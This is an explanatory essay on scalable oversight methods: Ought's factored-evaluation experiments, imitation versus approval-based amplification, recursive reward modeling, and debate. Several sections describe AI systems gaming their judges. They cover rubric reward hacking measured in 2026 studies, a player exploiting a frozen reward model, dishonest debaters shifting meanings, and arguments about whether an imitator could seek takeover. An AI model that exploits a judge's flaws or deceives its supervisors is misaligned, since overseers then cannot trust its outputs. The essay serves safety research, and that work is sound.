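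The example of the activists shows why even a well-chosen quote may fail. The review describes one character as a Stanford-trained former aid worker, a phrase that would fit easily into a rebuttal. But a judge who reads only that phrase doesn't know that he is one of the activists, or how old the others are. Someone who reads the review from the beginning learns these things a few paragraphs apart and easily puts them together. The second expert had done this and could have written "these activists are adults", but the rules didn't allow it.

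#### Evidence that was never there

In 8 of the 9 false acceptances, judges missed that the argument lacked necessary evidence. One expert claimed that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached audiences worldwide even though China had banned the film. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasized the film's politics and its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban.

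None of the subclaims connects the reviewer's excitement to the film's politics, although together they seem to support the claim. The reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges didn't notice that the argument moves from being glad that a film is spreading to being glad that its political statement is spreading.

The judges could have found the gap despite the context limit, because they could see the root claim and all four subclaims, and comparing the wording was enough. Ought also listed the complexity of individual steps as a cause in 8 of the 9 false acceptances. That fits this case well, since a judge had to keep several long statements in mind and notice which of them were about something different.

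The second expert couldn't help much either, because the expert couldn't quote a sentence from a review to prove that something was missing from it. The rules didn't allow a short, accurate objection such as "none of these subclaims says that the reviewer was glad about the politics".

#### An impression made by a whole paragraph

True claims failed for different reasons. In 6 of the 12 false rejections, the evidence was ambiguous or too indirect to fit into a small tree. For example, a critic may spend two paragraphs on a film's scenes to convey that it is innovative, without using the word "innovative".

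Ought's example is a paragraph from a film review. It describes Ruth, who endures an old racist at the nursing home where she works, a pickup truck blowing smoke into traffic, and a man in a bar who spoils the book she is reading. No single sentence reveals much about whether the film is good, but the paragraph as a whole is positive. A judge who sees only two of the sentences might reasonably answer that they prove nothing.

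The example is not ideal, because the critic later calls the film "worth seeing" in the same review, and an expert arguing that the critic liked it could have quoted that. It is also unclear how many of the rejections came from indirect evidence alone. Ought gave it as the only cause for just one of the six trees. In the other five, the expert had also made a mistake in building the tree, or it was unclear whether the root claim was true.

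Unclear root claims contributed to 5 of the 12 false rejections. In 3 of the 9 false acceptances, the root claim was "not necessarily false", although an expert had been at least 90% sure whether it was true or false. In those eight cases, the expert the judges disagreed with may have been wrong.

### Which problems would a better design remove?

Better preparation would remove some of these errors. Several people could check each root claim before anyone builds a tree for it, and experts could get more feedback on their trees. Ought attributed 8 of the 12 false rejections partly to mistakes by the experts who built the arguments, and dividing the work does not make such mistakes inevitable.

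The ban on explanations is also a fault of this particular design. Ought proposed letting a rebuttal be a claim, with supporting quotes and a rebuttal of its own. The second expert could then have said that the activists are adults and sent the supporting evidence to another judge. The added steps create more opportunities to reject a sound argument, but the expert can name a flaw that no quotation shows. *ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a related structure, in which language models judge supporting and attacking arguments.

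*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) gives some reason to doubt that explanations would help as much as Ought hoped. People who knew a long text wrote convincing explanations for a correct and an incorrect answer. Other people, who hadn't read the full text, were no more accurate with these explanations than without them, though excerpts that a person had selected from the text did help. Perhaps the explanations for the incorrect answer roughly cancelled out those for the correct one. But nobody checked the explanations step by step, as Ought's judges would have done, so this is only moderate evidence against its proposal.

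Andreas Stuhlmüller, who worked on the 2020 experiment, later raised the same issue about negative results from debates of one or two turns, wondering how much they come from supervising with small contexts itself and how much from incidental choices about how people interact with the models. For Ought's own experiment, the answer seems to depend on the kind of error.

Missing evidence will be a problem for any method that depends on people judging arguments, whether or not they divide the work. An expert who can explain an objection should make the gaps easier to see. Smaller steps should also help, since two short statements are easier to compare than five long ones. Divided checking has more trouble with evidence that becomes convincing only over a whole passage. Ought expected larger trees to handle such evidence better, and they might, but the weakest-link rule is badly suited to it.

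Suppose a review contains ten independent hints that the critic liked a film, each 1.5 times as likely to appear if the critic did. Starting from even odds, a judge who sees one hint should put the chance that the critic liked the film at 60%. A reader who sees all ten multiplies the odds by 1.5 ten times, which gives about 58 to 1, or 98%. If the expert builds a tree in which each hint has to establish the claim by itself, every step looks weak and the argument fails. The expert can instead use ten modest subclaims, such as that the critic describes Ruth's troubles with sympathy, and let the judge at the root combine them. This can work, but that judge then has to make nearly the same subtle judgment as someone reading the whole passage, working from summaries instead of the critic's own words.

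Some steps remain matters of judgment however finely the work is divided. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that existing methods for supervising AI systems assume one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, but that experts will disagree about some subtasks of hard problems. Its example is judging how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether another model is scheming. If the judge gets this wrong, every argument that relies on the experiment may be invalid. According to the paper, dividing the work is still useful as long as each subtask is easier to judge correctly than the whole.

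Ought's experiment can't show whether its pieces met that condition, because it had no group of ordinary participants who read the complete reviews and judged the same root claims. If such a group had agreed with the experts almost every time, the errors at depth 2 could be attributed to dividing the work. If the group had also disagreed with the experts about a third of the claims, the claims themselves would be the more likely cause. The experts' answers don't settle this, because the expert who decided whether a claim was true had also written it. Ought suspected that the task was not clear enough to its judges, and suggested starting again with a simpler one, such as judging arguments about arithmetic.

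### Flaws that Ought listed

The same expert wrote both the root claim and the argument for it, and was told to choose claims that suited a depth-2 tree. These experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment. The claims also stayed close to the text, because a small tree has no room for a long chain of inference. Good results on such claims might not carry over to claims chosen by someone else. Ought was somewhat reassured that its results were mediocre, since an especially convenient set of claims should have produced better ones.

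Another of its concerns, more serious for the procedure's purpose, is that inexperienced experts may be worse at arguing for false claims than for true ones. If so, the judges might have been detecting weak arguments instead of false claims, and would do worse against an expert who was good at deception. Ought wanted its method to work even against a very strong malicious expert, but did not establish how strong the arguments for false claims were in this experiment.

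Ought also had too few participants to give every step to someone new, so many of them judged several steps of the same tree and could have pieced together more of the argument than they were supposed to know. Ought avoided giving people multiple steps of a tree when it could, never showed anyone both the depth-1 and the depth-2 version of a tree, and excluded judgments from people who said they had been influenced. The number of judgments per step varied, and the instructions changed slightly during the experiment. Ought doubted that these changes had much effect, but recommended that a future experiment fix more of its design in advance.

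### The experiment without a sequel

Ought next wanted to show that accuracy improves with depth. It wrote that a tree of depth 5 should settle more claims than one of depth 2, and that the method should eventually work for whole collections of books. Ultimately, it wrote, people with no knowledge of a field would be able to spot-check complicated arguments by its experts.

Ought never published such an experiment. Evans (2020) shared the results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, and the post received a single comment. The commenter, Wei Dai, had found nothing more recent, thought the results were not very conclusive, and asked what had happened and what it implied for this approach to AI safety. Nobody replied. In the publication list on Ought's *Updates* page, the next entry after the claim trees is about fundraising, and the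 one after that is about forecasting.

In February 2020, Ought (2020) announced that it had received $3.8 million in donations. It still described its work as small in scale and done mostly with human experts, while it developed methods that should also work for machine reasoning on a very large scale. But Ought later said that it had already finished its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and had since been building Elicit, a software tool for reasoning.

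Elicit began as a tool for forecasting when there is too little data for a statistical model and people must rely on judgment. Users could break a question into parts and attach probabilities and notes to them. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) says software would gradually take over more of this work, until it suggested entire decompositions for people to accept or reject. Users could still check parts of the reasoning when they couldn't check all of it. Ought considered human work too expensive to make good reasoning widely available, but it did not claim its earlier research had shown how to train machines to reason well. It called factored cognition, factored evaluation and debate "yet unproven".

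Elicit later became an assistant for finding and analyzing academic papers. In 2022, Ought described it as an implementation of factored cognition and gave an example. To decide whether a medical study was double-blind, meaning neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was getting the treatment, the software could ask about each group separately. For the participants, it could ask whether there was a placebo, then which paragraphs mention placebos, and finally whether a particular paragraph states that there was one. This is mostly factored generation, and there are no rival experts to choose between.

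Having users also gave Ought a better way to choose its research tasks. In the earlier experiments, it had struggled to decide whether people should reason about essays, SAT questions, film reviews or forecasting questions. With a product, it could study the questions researchers were asking, though it acknowledged that the most useful features sometimes taught it nothing new about AI safety.

In September 2023, Elicit became an independent company and most of Ought's staff moved there. Ought (2023) expected its operations to be minimal for the next few years. The claim trees from 2020, published with all the judgments and the judges' written explanations, remained Ought's last published data on factored evaluation with people.

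## Training on demonstrations or on judgments: amplification and reward modeling

Ought's fourth reason for switching to factored evaluation was that it gives a model in training a score to raise instead of an example to copy. The same workers could provide either scores or examples, but the choice affects what the model can learn from them and how it fails.

### Two objectives

Let M be the model in training, and let p(A | Q) be the probability that M gives answer A to question Q. Let Amp(M) be the amplified system, a person with several copies of M as assistants. In factored generation, Amp(M) answers Q. In factored evaluation, it answers a different question, "How good is answer A to question Q?", with a score s(Q, A). The two training objectives are then:

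- Imitation: maximize the average of log p(A | Q), where Amp(M) writes the answers.
- Approval: maximize the average of s(Q, A), where M writes the answers.

Both averages are over many questions. Developers keep Amp(M) fixed during a round of training, then rebuild it with copies of the improved model.

The main difference is who writes the answers. Suppose Amp(M) gives answer A to a question 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time, and never produces answer C. If asked to score them, it would score A at 0.8, B at 0.6 and C at 0.9. A model that imitates Amp(M) perfectly gives A and B at the same rates, for an average score of 0.72. A model that maximizes approval always gives C. C may be an excellent answer that the person and the assistants would never have found, or a bad answer that fools them. Much of the disagreement about training on scores is over how often it will find each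 kind of answer.

The two objectives also give the model different amounts of information. A 100-word demonstration shows the model which word should come next at each of 100 positions. A score is one number for the whole answer, so the training algorithm has to determine how much each word contributed to it. This is a reinforcement learning problem, even though each question is separate from the others.

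### Saunders's two update rules

In *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, William Saunders (posting as William_S, 2019) argued that the two kinds of training differ less than they seem to. He wrote out one model update for each, and both search for A*, the answer to Q that Amp(M) would score highest.

His imitation update starts with an answer from M. It draws another answer from the set of all possible answers, has Amp(M) score both, and keeps the one with the higher score. After repeating this for a chosen number of draws, it adjusts M along the gradient ∇p(A* | Q), the direction that most quickly raises the probability of A*, the answer it ends up with.

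The reinforcement learning update uses a standard method called REINFORCE. It draws a single answer A from M and adjusts the model along s(Q, A) ∇log p(A | Q). An answer that scores 0.9 therefore gets three times the weight of one that scores 0.3. Since ∇log p = ∇p / p, the average of this adjustment over the model's answers is

Σ p(A | Q) s(Q, A) ∇log p(A | Q) = Σ s(Q, A) ∇p(A | Q) = ∇ Σ p(A | Q) s(Q, A).

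The last sum is the model's average score, so REINFORCE raises the average score even though it uses only one answer at a time.

Saunders claims that with perfect distillation and unlimited computation, both updates converge to the highest-scoring answer. The imitation update eventually samples every possible answer and keeps the best. REINFORCE stops improving only when the model always gives the best answer, since no other behavior has as high an average score.

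The claim depends heavily on unlimited computation. One of Saunders's examples is a question with an answer of fewer than 100 characters. There are about 10^143 strings of 100 lowercase letters and spaces, so drawing them at random is not a practical way to find the answer. The claim shows that neither update can perform tasks that are impossible for the other, but it implies little about any affordable training run.

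Saunders expected the imitation update to be faster in practice when the model starts from good human examples, because the model then doesn't have to discover good answers by trial and error. He thought imitation might also produce fewer surprises, but that REINFORCE might be faster when the human examples are poor or hard for the model to reproduce exactly. He was most optimistic about systems that combine the two.

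Rohin Shah objected that the imitation update isn't imitation. If you replace the score from Amp(M) with a video game's score, you get an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that combines random search with gradient steps. To imitate Amp(M), you would have Amp(M) answer many questions and train M on those answers. Saunders replied that the person being imitated may do anything, including search through every possible answer for the highest-scoring one. Ruling this out without making the system less capable would be difficult.

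Shah is right about the algorithm, so the convergence claim needs a condition: imitation leads to the highest-scoring answer only if the demonstrator was already searching for it. If the demonstrator thinks of three answers and writes down the best one, the model learns to do about as well as the demonstrator, however long the training lasts.

### Which proposals use which objective

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes imitative amplification, which repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M), from approval-based amplification, which trains M to maximize the approval of Amp(M).

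| Proposal | What the divided work supplies | What the model learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Imitative amplification | An answer | Give the same answer |
| Approval-based amplification | A judgment of the model's answer | Give answers that score well |
| Recursive reward modeling | Help for a user who judges the model's behavior | Behave in ways that a model of the user's judgments scores highly |

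With unlimited data and an unlimited model, imitative amplification approaches an enormous tree of people who consult one another, which Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". This is factored generation with a person in every position. Approval-based amplification approaches a tree in which people alternate with models trained to win their approval. Hubinger thinks it would be quite difficult to guarantee that this second tree is safe, because any of the models might have learned to game the judgment of the person evaluating it.

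The 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues used imitation. One task was to apply a rearrangement of 64 items up to 64 times and report where an item ends up. To apply it 20 times, the system gets the result of 10 applications from M, then uses M again to apply 10 more from there. A short program, rather than a person, split the questions this way. Across five such tasks, M needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while a model that learned from correct answers needed tens of millions of answers. M was always slightly less accurate than the amplified system it imitated, and the two improved together.

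We already know how to divide these tasks, so the experiments don't show that people could divide real problems. But they show that a model can learn from an amplified version of itself without seeing an answer key. Christiano and colleagues already suspected that many important applications would involve learning a reward function from the amplified system instead of copying its answers, so Ought's switch the following year was less of a break with amplification than it may appear.

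#### Recursive reward modeling

In ordinary reward modeling, the user only has to recognize good results, and the training algorithm identifies which actions led to them. Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks, recognizing good results is easier than producing the right behavior. They mention yes-or-no questions as an exception, since judging whether "yes" is correct takes about as much work as answering the question. Asking for an explanation along with the answer makes checking easier.

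Some results are too long or too technical for a user to judge alone. In recursive reward modeling, the user judges them with help from assistant models trained in earlier rounds of reward modeling. Suppose developers want a model that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for each piece of feedback would take too long, so one assistant can summarize the plot, another can check the grammar, and others can describe how the characters develop or how well the prose flows. The user first trains each assistant on its simpler task, then uses their combined reports to judge the novel.

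This is factored evaluation without rival experts. Leike and colleagues describe it as an instance of amplification that uses reward modeling in place of imitation. They warn that the assistants' tasks must together cover the whole judgment. If no assistant checks whether the ending makes sense, training doesn't push the model to write a sensible one, and the model may sacrifice the ending for something that earns reward. It is also an open question whether small mistakes by the assistants lead to larger mistakes by the models they help train.

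Saunders asked how a model that learns to give better answers could also become a better judge in the next round, using the example of choosing a move in an Atari game. He answered that judging a move involves questions such as "What is the most useful information about the consequences of this move?" A model can also learn to answer such questions by maximizing a score, and better information improves its judgments.

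### When the closest copy is a failure

Christiano's *Against mimicry* gives an example of how imitation can go wrong. A person demonstrates how to stack some blocks. In 95% of trials the person succeeds in about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses. A robot learning from these demonstrations can also stack the blocks, but it needs 10 seconds. It can also fail in nearly the same way as the person.

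The robot imitates the person most closely by failing every time, because it then matches what the person does in one trial out of twenty. If it stacks the blocks slowly, it never matches, because the person never takes 10 seconds.

The imitation objective gives the same result. Suppose the robot stacks the blocks slowly with probability q and otherwise fails, apart from a tiny, fixed chance of a fast success. The 95% of demonstrations that are fast successes contribute the same amount to the objective whatever q is. The failures contribute about 0.05 × log(1 − q), which is highest when q is zero. If the robot were instead trained on a score of 1 for a finished stack and 0 for a collapse, it would learn to stack the blocks slowly every time.

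For this task, we could define closeness so that a slow success is closer to a fast success than a collapse is. Defining closeness is much harder when the demonstrations are written answers, because changing one word can make a correct answer wrong, and two correct answers may share hardly any words. Someone would have to judge which differences matter, so the method would still depend on a judge. *Against mimicry* reaches a similar conclusion and recommends maximizing an objective, such as a rater's score for how well the robot reproduces the intended behavior.

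#### A teacher that outgrows its student

Amplification makes this problem worse because it is meant to produce a teacher that is better than its student. After each round, the copies are stronger, and so is the group they form with the person. But the model has a fixed size, so at some point it can't compute in one attempt what the group computes in thousands of steps.

Suppose the amplified system answers a mathematical question with a one-page proof 95% of the time, and otherwise writes "I could not settle this." A model that can only find long, clumsy proofs may imitate it best by always giving up. A model trained on scores could earn some credit for a clumsy proof. Christiano says he wrote *Against mimicry* mainly because of this case, in which a model imitates an amplified system.

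Wei Dai suggested that the amplified system, acting as teacher, could simplify its demonstrations, as people do when they teach children. It might then gradually make them harder. When the model stopped learning, the amplified system would return to easier demonstrations and then try a different way of performing the task.

Christiano had earlier proposed something similar in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, as a game for a person, a model and an evaluator. The person always completes the task, but tries to make the evaluator mistake the attempt for the model's. The model is trained to pass for the person. With the blocks, the person would learn to take 10 seconds, and the robot could then copy a successful attempt. The game doesn't reward anyone for the effects of the model's actions, so training doesn't search for actions that merely look successful.

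The model learns only what both players can do. If the person can only walk and the model can only crawl, neither can imitate the other, and the model doesn't learn to move. The person also has to understand how the evaluator tells them from the model, which may be difficult when the evaluator is a neural network. If the teacher gives up some of its ability in every round, the next amplification has to add more than was lost for the system to keep improving. Dai's proposal is a reasonable answer when the student is slightly too weak, but it can't remove the limit on what the student can represent.

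### Training against the judge

Dai was more worried about training on scores. Suppose the judge has a flaw that gives some bad answer a very high score. A model that learns by trial and error will eventually produce this answer by chance. Training will then make the answer more likely, so it will be reinforced again and again. The model doesn't need to intend to deceive anyone, since it may expose the flaw by accident while reasoning about an unrelated topic.

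If the model initially gives such an answer once in a million attempts, the answer has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of appearing in 50 attempts and is practically certain to appear in ten million. Imitation reinforces it only if the amplified system writes it as a demonstration.

Saunders agreed that this was a problem, but thought it affected imitation too. He hoped that one of two methods could make the judge robust. The judge could spend more effort on each answer as the number of attempts grows, which would work if any judge with enough computing power would reject every bad answer. Or it could reject many good answers to be sure of rejecting the bad ones. He acknowledged that nobody had yet shown that either method would work.

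#### Staying close to the original model

One of Christiano's suggestions was to keep the trained model close to an imitation of the amplified system. For example, the model could choose at random from the best 1% of the answers that the imitation would give, an approach called quantilization. This makes no answer more than 100 times as likely as it was under the imitation. If the imitation would give an answer that exploits the judge once in a million attempts, the trained model would give it at most once in 10,000. The same limit applies to an equally rare brilliant answer. The method is safer but less capable because it searches less.

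More commonly, developers subtract a penalty from the reward, and the penalty grows as the model's behavior moves away from the original model's. This is called KL regularization, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The original model is usually a prediction of what trusted people would do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show that if the original model is a Bayesian predictor, which considers several explanations of the evidence at once, the penalty may fail to control the trained model. The trained model can stay close to an uncertain prediction of a person's behavior while doing something that person would never do.

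#### Christiano's main reply

Christiano was more concerned that developers would have to fix the judge's flaws anyway. Searching through many actions for the one a judge scores highest is a good way to solve problems, and a system that couldn't do this in use would fall behind systems that could. The people in an amplified system also search for good answers, and amplification makes their search more powerful. A system trained to imitate their answers would therefore learn any bad ones that their search had led them to accept. He mainly hoped to solve this through security amplification, his term for using many copies of a system to build one with fewer exploitable flaws.

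Dai replied that letting the person and the assistants search is probably safer than letting the training algorithm do it. They know what the question is about, so they can decide how many candidates to consider and avoid those likely to trigger a flaw. A training algorithm searches the same way on every question, with safeguards its designers chose in advance.

Christiano is right that imitation doesn't remove the need for a reliable judge. But Dai's point still favors imitation as long as the amplified system considers far fewer answers than training would. This advantage shrinks as the system grows, because thousands of copies that each compare dozens of answers may also find a rare flaw.

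#### A second skill

Shah separately objected that the switch requires training two skills instead of one. In imitative amplification, each round trains a model to perform tasks, which also makes it a better assistant in the next round. With factored evaluation, each round needs a model that is good at judging, and developers must also train for performing the tasks, even if one model learns both skills. Factored generation has an advantage if performing a task requires different subquestions from judging it.

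For example, the fantasy novel's assistants have learned to summarize plots and check grammar, so they can help judge a novel, but none of them has learned to write one. Ought's plan to use experts trained end to end requires less of this extra training, because developers would build capable models anyway. They would only have to add the judges, but the results described earlier suggest they can't assume that a model that answers questions well will also judge answers well.

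### How models exploit scores in practice

Having a tree of workers score every answer in a training run would take too much work, so developers use a less demanding substitute, such as a reward model, which adds its own mistakes to the judge's. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment in which researchers stopped updating a reward model and trained a new player against it. The reward model's estimate of the player's performance kept rising while the player's actual game score plummeted. The player was exploiting flaws in the reward model, a problem that Leike and colleagues call possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling. Continuing to collect feedback during training helps, because users can correct a flaw after the player starts to exploit it.

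Two studies from 2026 measured exploitation when language models were the judges. Both used rubrics, which are lists of criteria for an answer. The reward is Σ w_k g_k / Σ w_k, where w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the judge decides that the answer meets that criterion and 0 otherwise. This splits the judgment by criterion, although the judge still reads the whole answer.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive model, judged the answers during training. A panel of three much stronger models then judged the same answers using the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted as met were rejected by all three panel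 models.

| Training judge | Subject | Share of newly accepted criteria that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, most of the model's apparent progress late in training was therefore not real in the panel's view. A separate medical benchmark supports this. The model's score on it peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain. Models of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern of exploitation. The stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but of the same kinds. In about a third of all cases, for instance, the judge accepted an answer that met only some parts of a criterion.

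A better judge didn't solve every problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues asked strong models to compare answers without a rubric, they preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's, even when the stronger judge had guided the training. Training had made answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but also less accurate, less relevant and less concise. Leike and colleagues had warned of this danger in 2018, saying that a model might neglect anything the divided judgment leaves out.

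Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found an even clearer decline. They also used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, and checked the results with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On medical questions, the training judge's score rose to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. On scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak to about 46%. Even if the two judges have different standards, a fixed difference couldn't make one score fall while the other rises.

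The researchers then left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so the model couldn't rely on the same shortcut every time. For the largest model, this raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by up to 7 points in science and 2 points in medicine. The science score still fell by at least 16 points from its peak. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair defects in the rubrics before training.

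All of these measurements depend on a stronger judge to reveal a weaker one's mistakes, and nobody will have one when the strongest available judge is already supervising the training. Mahmoud and colleagues found one signal that doesn't require a stronger judge. They let the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood, relative to the likelihood with the rubric, closely tracked the panel's scores and peaked within 100 training steps of them. Developers could use this signal to decide when to stop training, although a signal that works on these two subjects might not work against a more capable model.

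The results support Dai's concern that exploitation will grow with more training, at least when the judge is weak. With the stronger judge, the rate of exploitation stayed roughly level, which somewhat supports Christiano's view that the quality of the judge is the central problem. The results don't show that imitation would have done better, because neither study trained a model to copy answers from a comparable amplified system.

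### Is it safer to imitate?

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced system trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they had. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a poor imitation of a person. The better the system is at imitation, the less likely it should be to do this.

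Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve some part of the system pursuing a goal of its own. One is that accurate prediction requires deciding what to think about, and the part that makes these decisions might try to take over the world to get more computing power. They reply that the only visible effects of its decisions have been inside the computation that leads to a prediction. The simplest explanation of its experience is that its decisions have no other effects, so it would have no reason to plan actions in the outside world.

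This supports imitating people more than it supports imitative amplification. After a few rounds, the model is imitating a person with many capable assistants, and nobody has a record of how such a group behaves with great power. Even the record for individuals mostly shows how they behave without such power. The argument also depends on the system imitating well. In the example with the blocks, the closest available imitation was something the person rarely did, and *Against mimicry* concludes that imitation gives no guarantee that a system "won't do anything I wouldn't do". Still, an imitator's errors have no particular tendency to be the ones that best fool a judge, which is an advantage over training on scores.

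In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Steven Byrnes writes that he has never expected iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) to work very well. But he thinks there may be something to Christiano's older idea of an approval-directed agent, which does what its supervisor would approve of.

An agent that is rated after it acts can get a high rating by deceiving or brainwashing the supervisor. If the supervisor as they are now rates each plan before the agent carries it out, a plan to brainwash them gets a low rating. Byrnes compares this to a man who takes pride in his honesty because someone he admires values honesty. He could trick that person into thinking he is honest, but the plan doesn't appeal to him because he can imagine what they would think of it.

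Byrnes describes two unsolved problems. First, a person can't rate the billions of plans an agent might consider, so the agent needs a learned substitute for the supervisor, and the substitute may differ from the supervisor. This is close to the problem that Dai raised and that the rubric studies measured. Second, a supervisor can't rate a plan they don't understand, such as one that relies on a physics concept the agent has just invented. Amplification was supposed to solve this by giving the supervisor capable assistants. Byrnes doesn't think it will, and says he has no replacement yet.

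## Debate as checking along a single branch

A supervisor who can't follow an answer can have a second model argue against it. In the game that Irving and colleagues designed for this, two models each commit to an answer, then exchange a limited number of short statements in front of a human judge. Each model is trained to win as often as possible. The game is needed only for training, so later users can ask one model for its answer.

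"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them concedes because they don't expect another statement to change the judge's mind. The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's mild summers, because every statement has to answer the one before it. If Alice had responded to Bali by proposing Hawaii, she would have lost, because she would have been admitting that Alaska wasn't the best choice.

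Unlike the malicious expert in Ought's games, neither model has to lie. Both models may give the same answer, and a model may answer "I don't know" if it can defend that position. Irving and colleagues hope that training will lead both models to be honest. This hope depends on their central assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

### One dispute, followed to the bottom

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 64. The right answer is 18, but Alice says 19. She then has to give a count for each half of the range, and because the two counts must add up to 19, at least one of them is wrong. Bob names a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that half again, and they continue until a single number is left.

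| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 11 and 8 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 48–55 |
| 48–55 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 48–51 |
| 48–51 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 50–51 |
| 50–51 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 51 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 51 is prime. The judge divides 51 by 3, gets 17, and declares Bob the winner. The judge had to check six small sums and one number, while workers producing the count would have had to test all 64 numbers. Doubling the range adds only one split. For numbers up to 2^100, the debate takes 100 splits, whereas the best method Irving and colleagues knew for computing the count needs roughly 2^50 steps. If Alice had given the correct count, 18, she could have given correct counts at every split, and Bob would have had no error to point out.

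Alice must commit to both counts before Bob chooses. Otherwise, she would give the right count for the half he picked and put the error in the other one. Irving and colleagues observed this effect in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the games, even though the liar could use whichever of the nine wrong digits worked best. The liar had to name that digit in advance, and without this rule the honest player won 74.4% of the games.

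### How a debate differs from factored evaluation

Debate is a form of evaluation, since it starts with finished answers and ends with a preference between them. But the judge in a debate usually reads the whole transcript, while a judge in factored evaluation sees one step. The debaters also choose which branch to follow, whereas the judges in Ought's games chose it by asking questions. A judge in one of those games would have had to think to ask whether anything could prevent the trip to Bali. In a debate, Alice brings up the passport because it helps her win, so the judge does not have to think of the question, a task that Ought's participants found difficult.

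Reading the entire exchange also helps the judge, who may notice that a debater has contradicted an earlier statement or changed the meaning of a word. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe dishonest debaters who made an ambiguous statement early on and later gave it whichever meaning was most convenient. Their remedy is to save a copy of the model when it makes the statement and let the opponent ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument will come under attack, so it can't adapt its answer.

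The drawback is that the judge must be able to follow the whole exchange. Irving and colleagues consider a debate of 100 statements whose judge can understand only three at a time. In theory this is enough, as in the table above, where each row can be understood on its own. But they suspect people would make more mistakes this way. With a different judge for every few statements, debate would closely resemble Ought's Most Interesting Branch.

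Checking a single branch works best when one false step defeats the conclusion. When the evidence consists of many weak hints, one debater can summarize them and the other can challenge any part of the summary. Irving and colleagues expect this to work perfectly if the hints combine in a way as simple as addition, but are unsure about other cases.

### Harth's comparison with amplification

Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of essays formalizing factored cognition, thinks of debate as amplification plus an oracle for decompositions, a source that always supplies a good way to split a question. In his idealized debate, the first debater supports an answer with a list of statements, including the statement that the others together imply the answer. The second debater picks any statement on the list, and the first debater either supports it with another such list or ends the game. When the game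 ends, the judge has to confirm the last statement picked. Harth proves that with perfect debaters, an honest first debater can win exactly when the answer breaks down into statements the judge can confirm.

In amplification, a person has to find this breakdown without knowing the answer. Not knowing the answer doesn't matter for multiplication, which has a standard breakdown, but it can matter for the claim that there are infinitely many primes. The usual proof takes any finite list of primes and constructs a prime that isn't on it. A person who knows some mathematics can follow the construction once someone suggests it, but many people would never think to ask for it.

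The vacation example also fits Harth's view. Suppose there are 1,000 destinations and a person can compare only two at a time. Amplification needs something like a ten-round knockout tournament, while a debate needs one challenge, because Bob can name a better place than Alice's if there is one. Irving and colleagues add that amplification can gain the same advantage if developers train the model that writes the subquestions to expose wrong answers rather than to copy human questions.

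Harth's comparison is less convincing as a description of real debaters. An oracle is reliable by definition, but a debater may propose a misleading split, and the judge can trust the split only because an opponent would have attacked a bad one. So somebody has to find the bad statement as well as the good decomposition. Bob does this in the prime-counting debate, and Harth's idealization assumes that he always can.

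Amplification may also need the oracle less than it seems to. In a reply to Harth, Rohin Shah argued that a tree with a billion people or more could try many ways of splitting a question and keep the ones that work. If he is right, the oracle only saves work, though that work may be too much to do in practice.

### What unlimited debaters can settle

Complexity theory gives a more precise comparison. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time. If H answers questions by itself, it can solve the problems in P. If a model proposes an answer and H checks it, they can solve the problems in NP. Now let Alice make a statement x and Bob make a reply y. Alice can win the debate about a question q if

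∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

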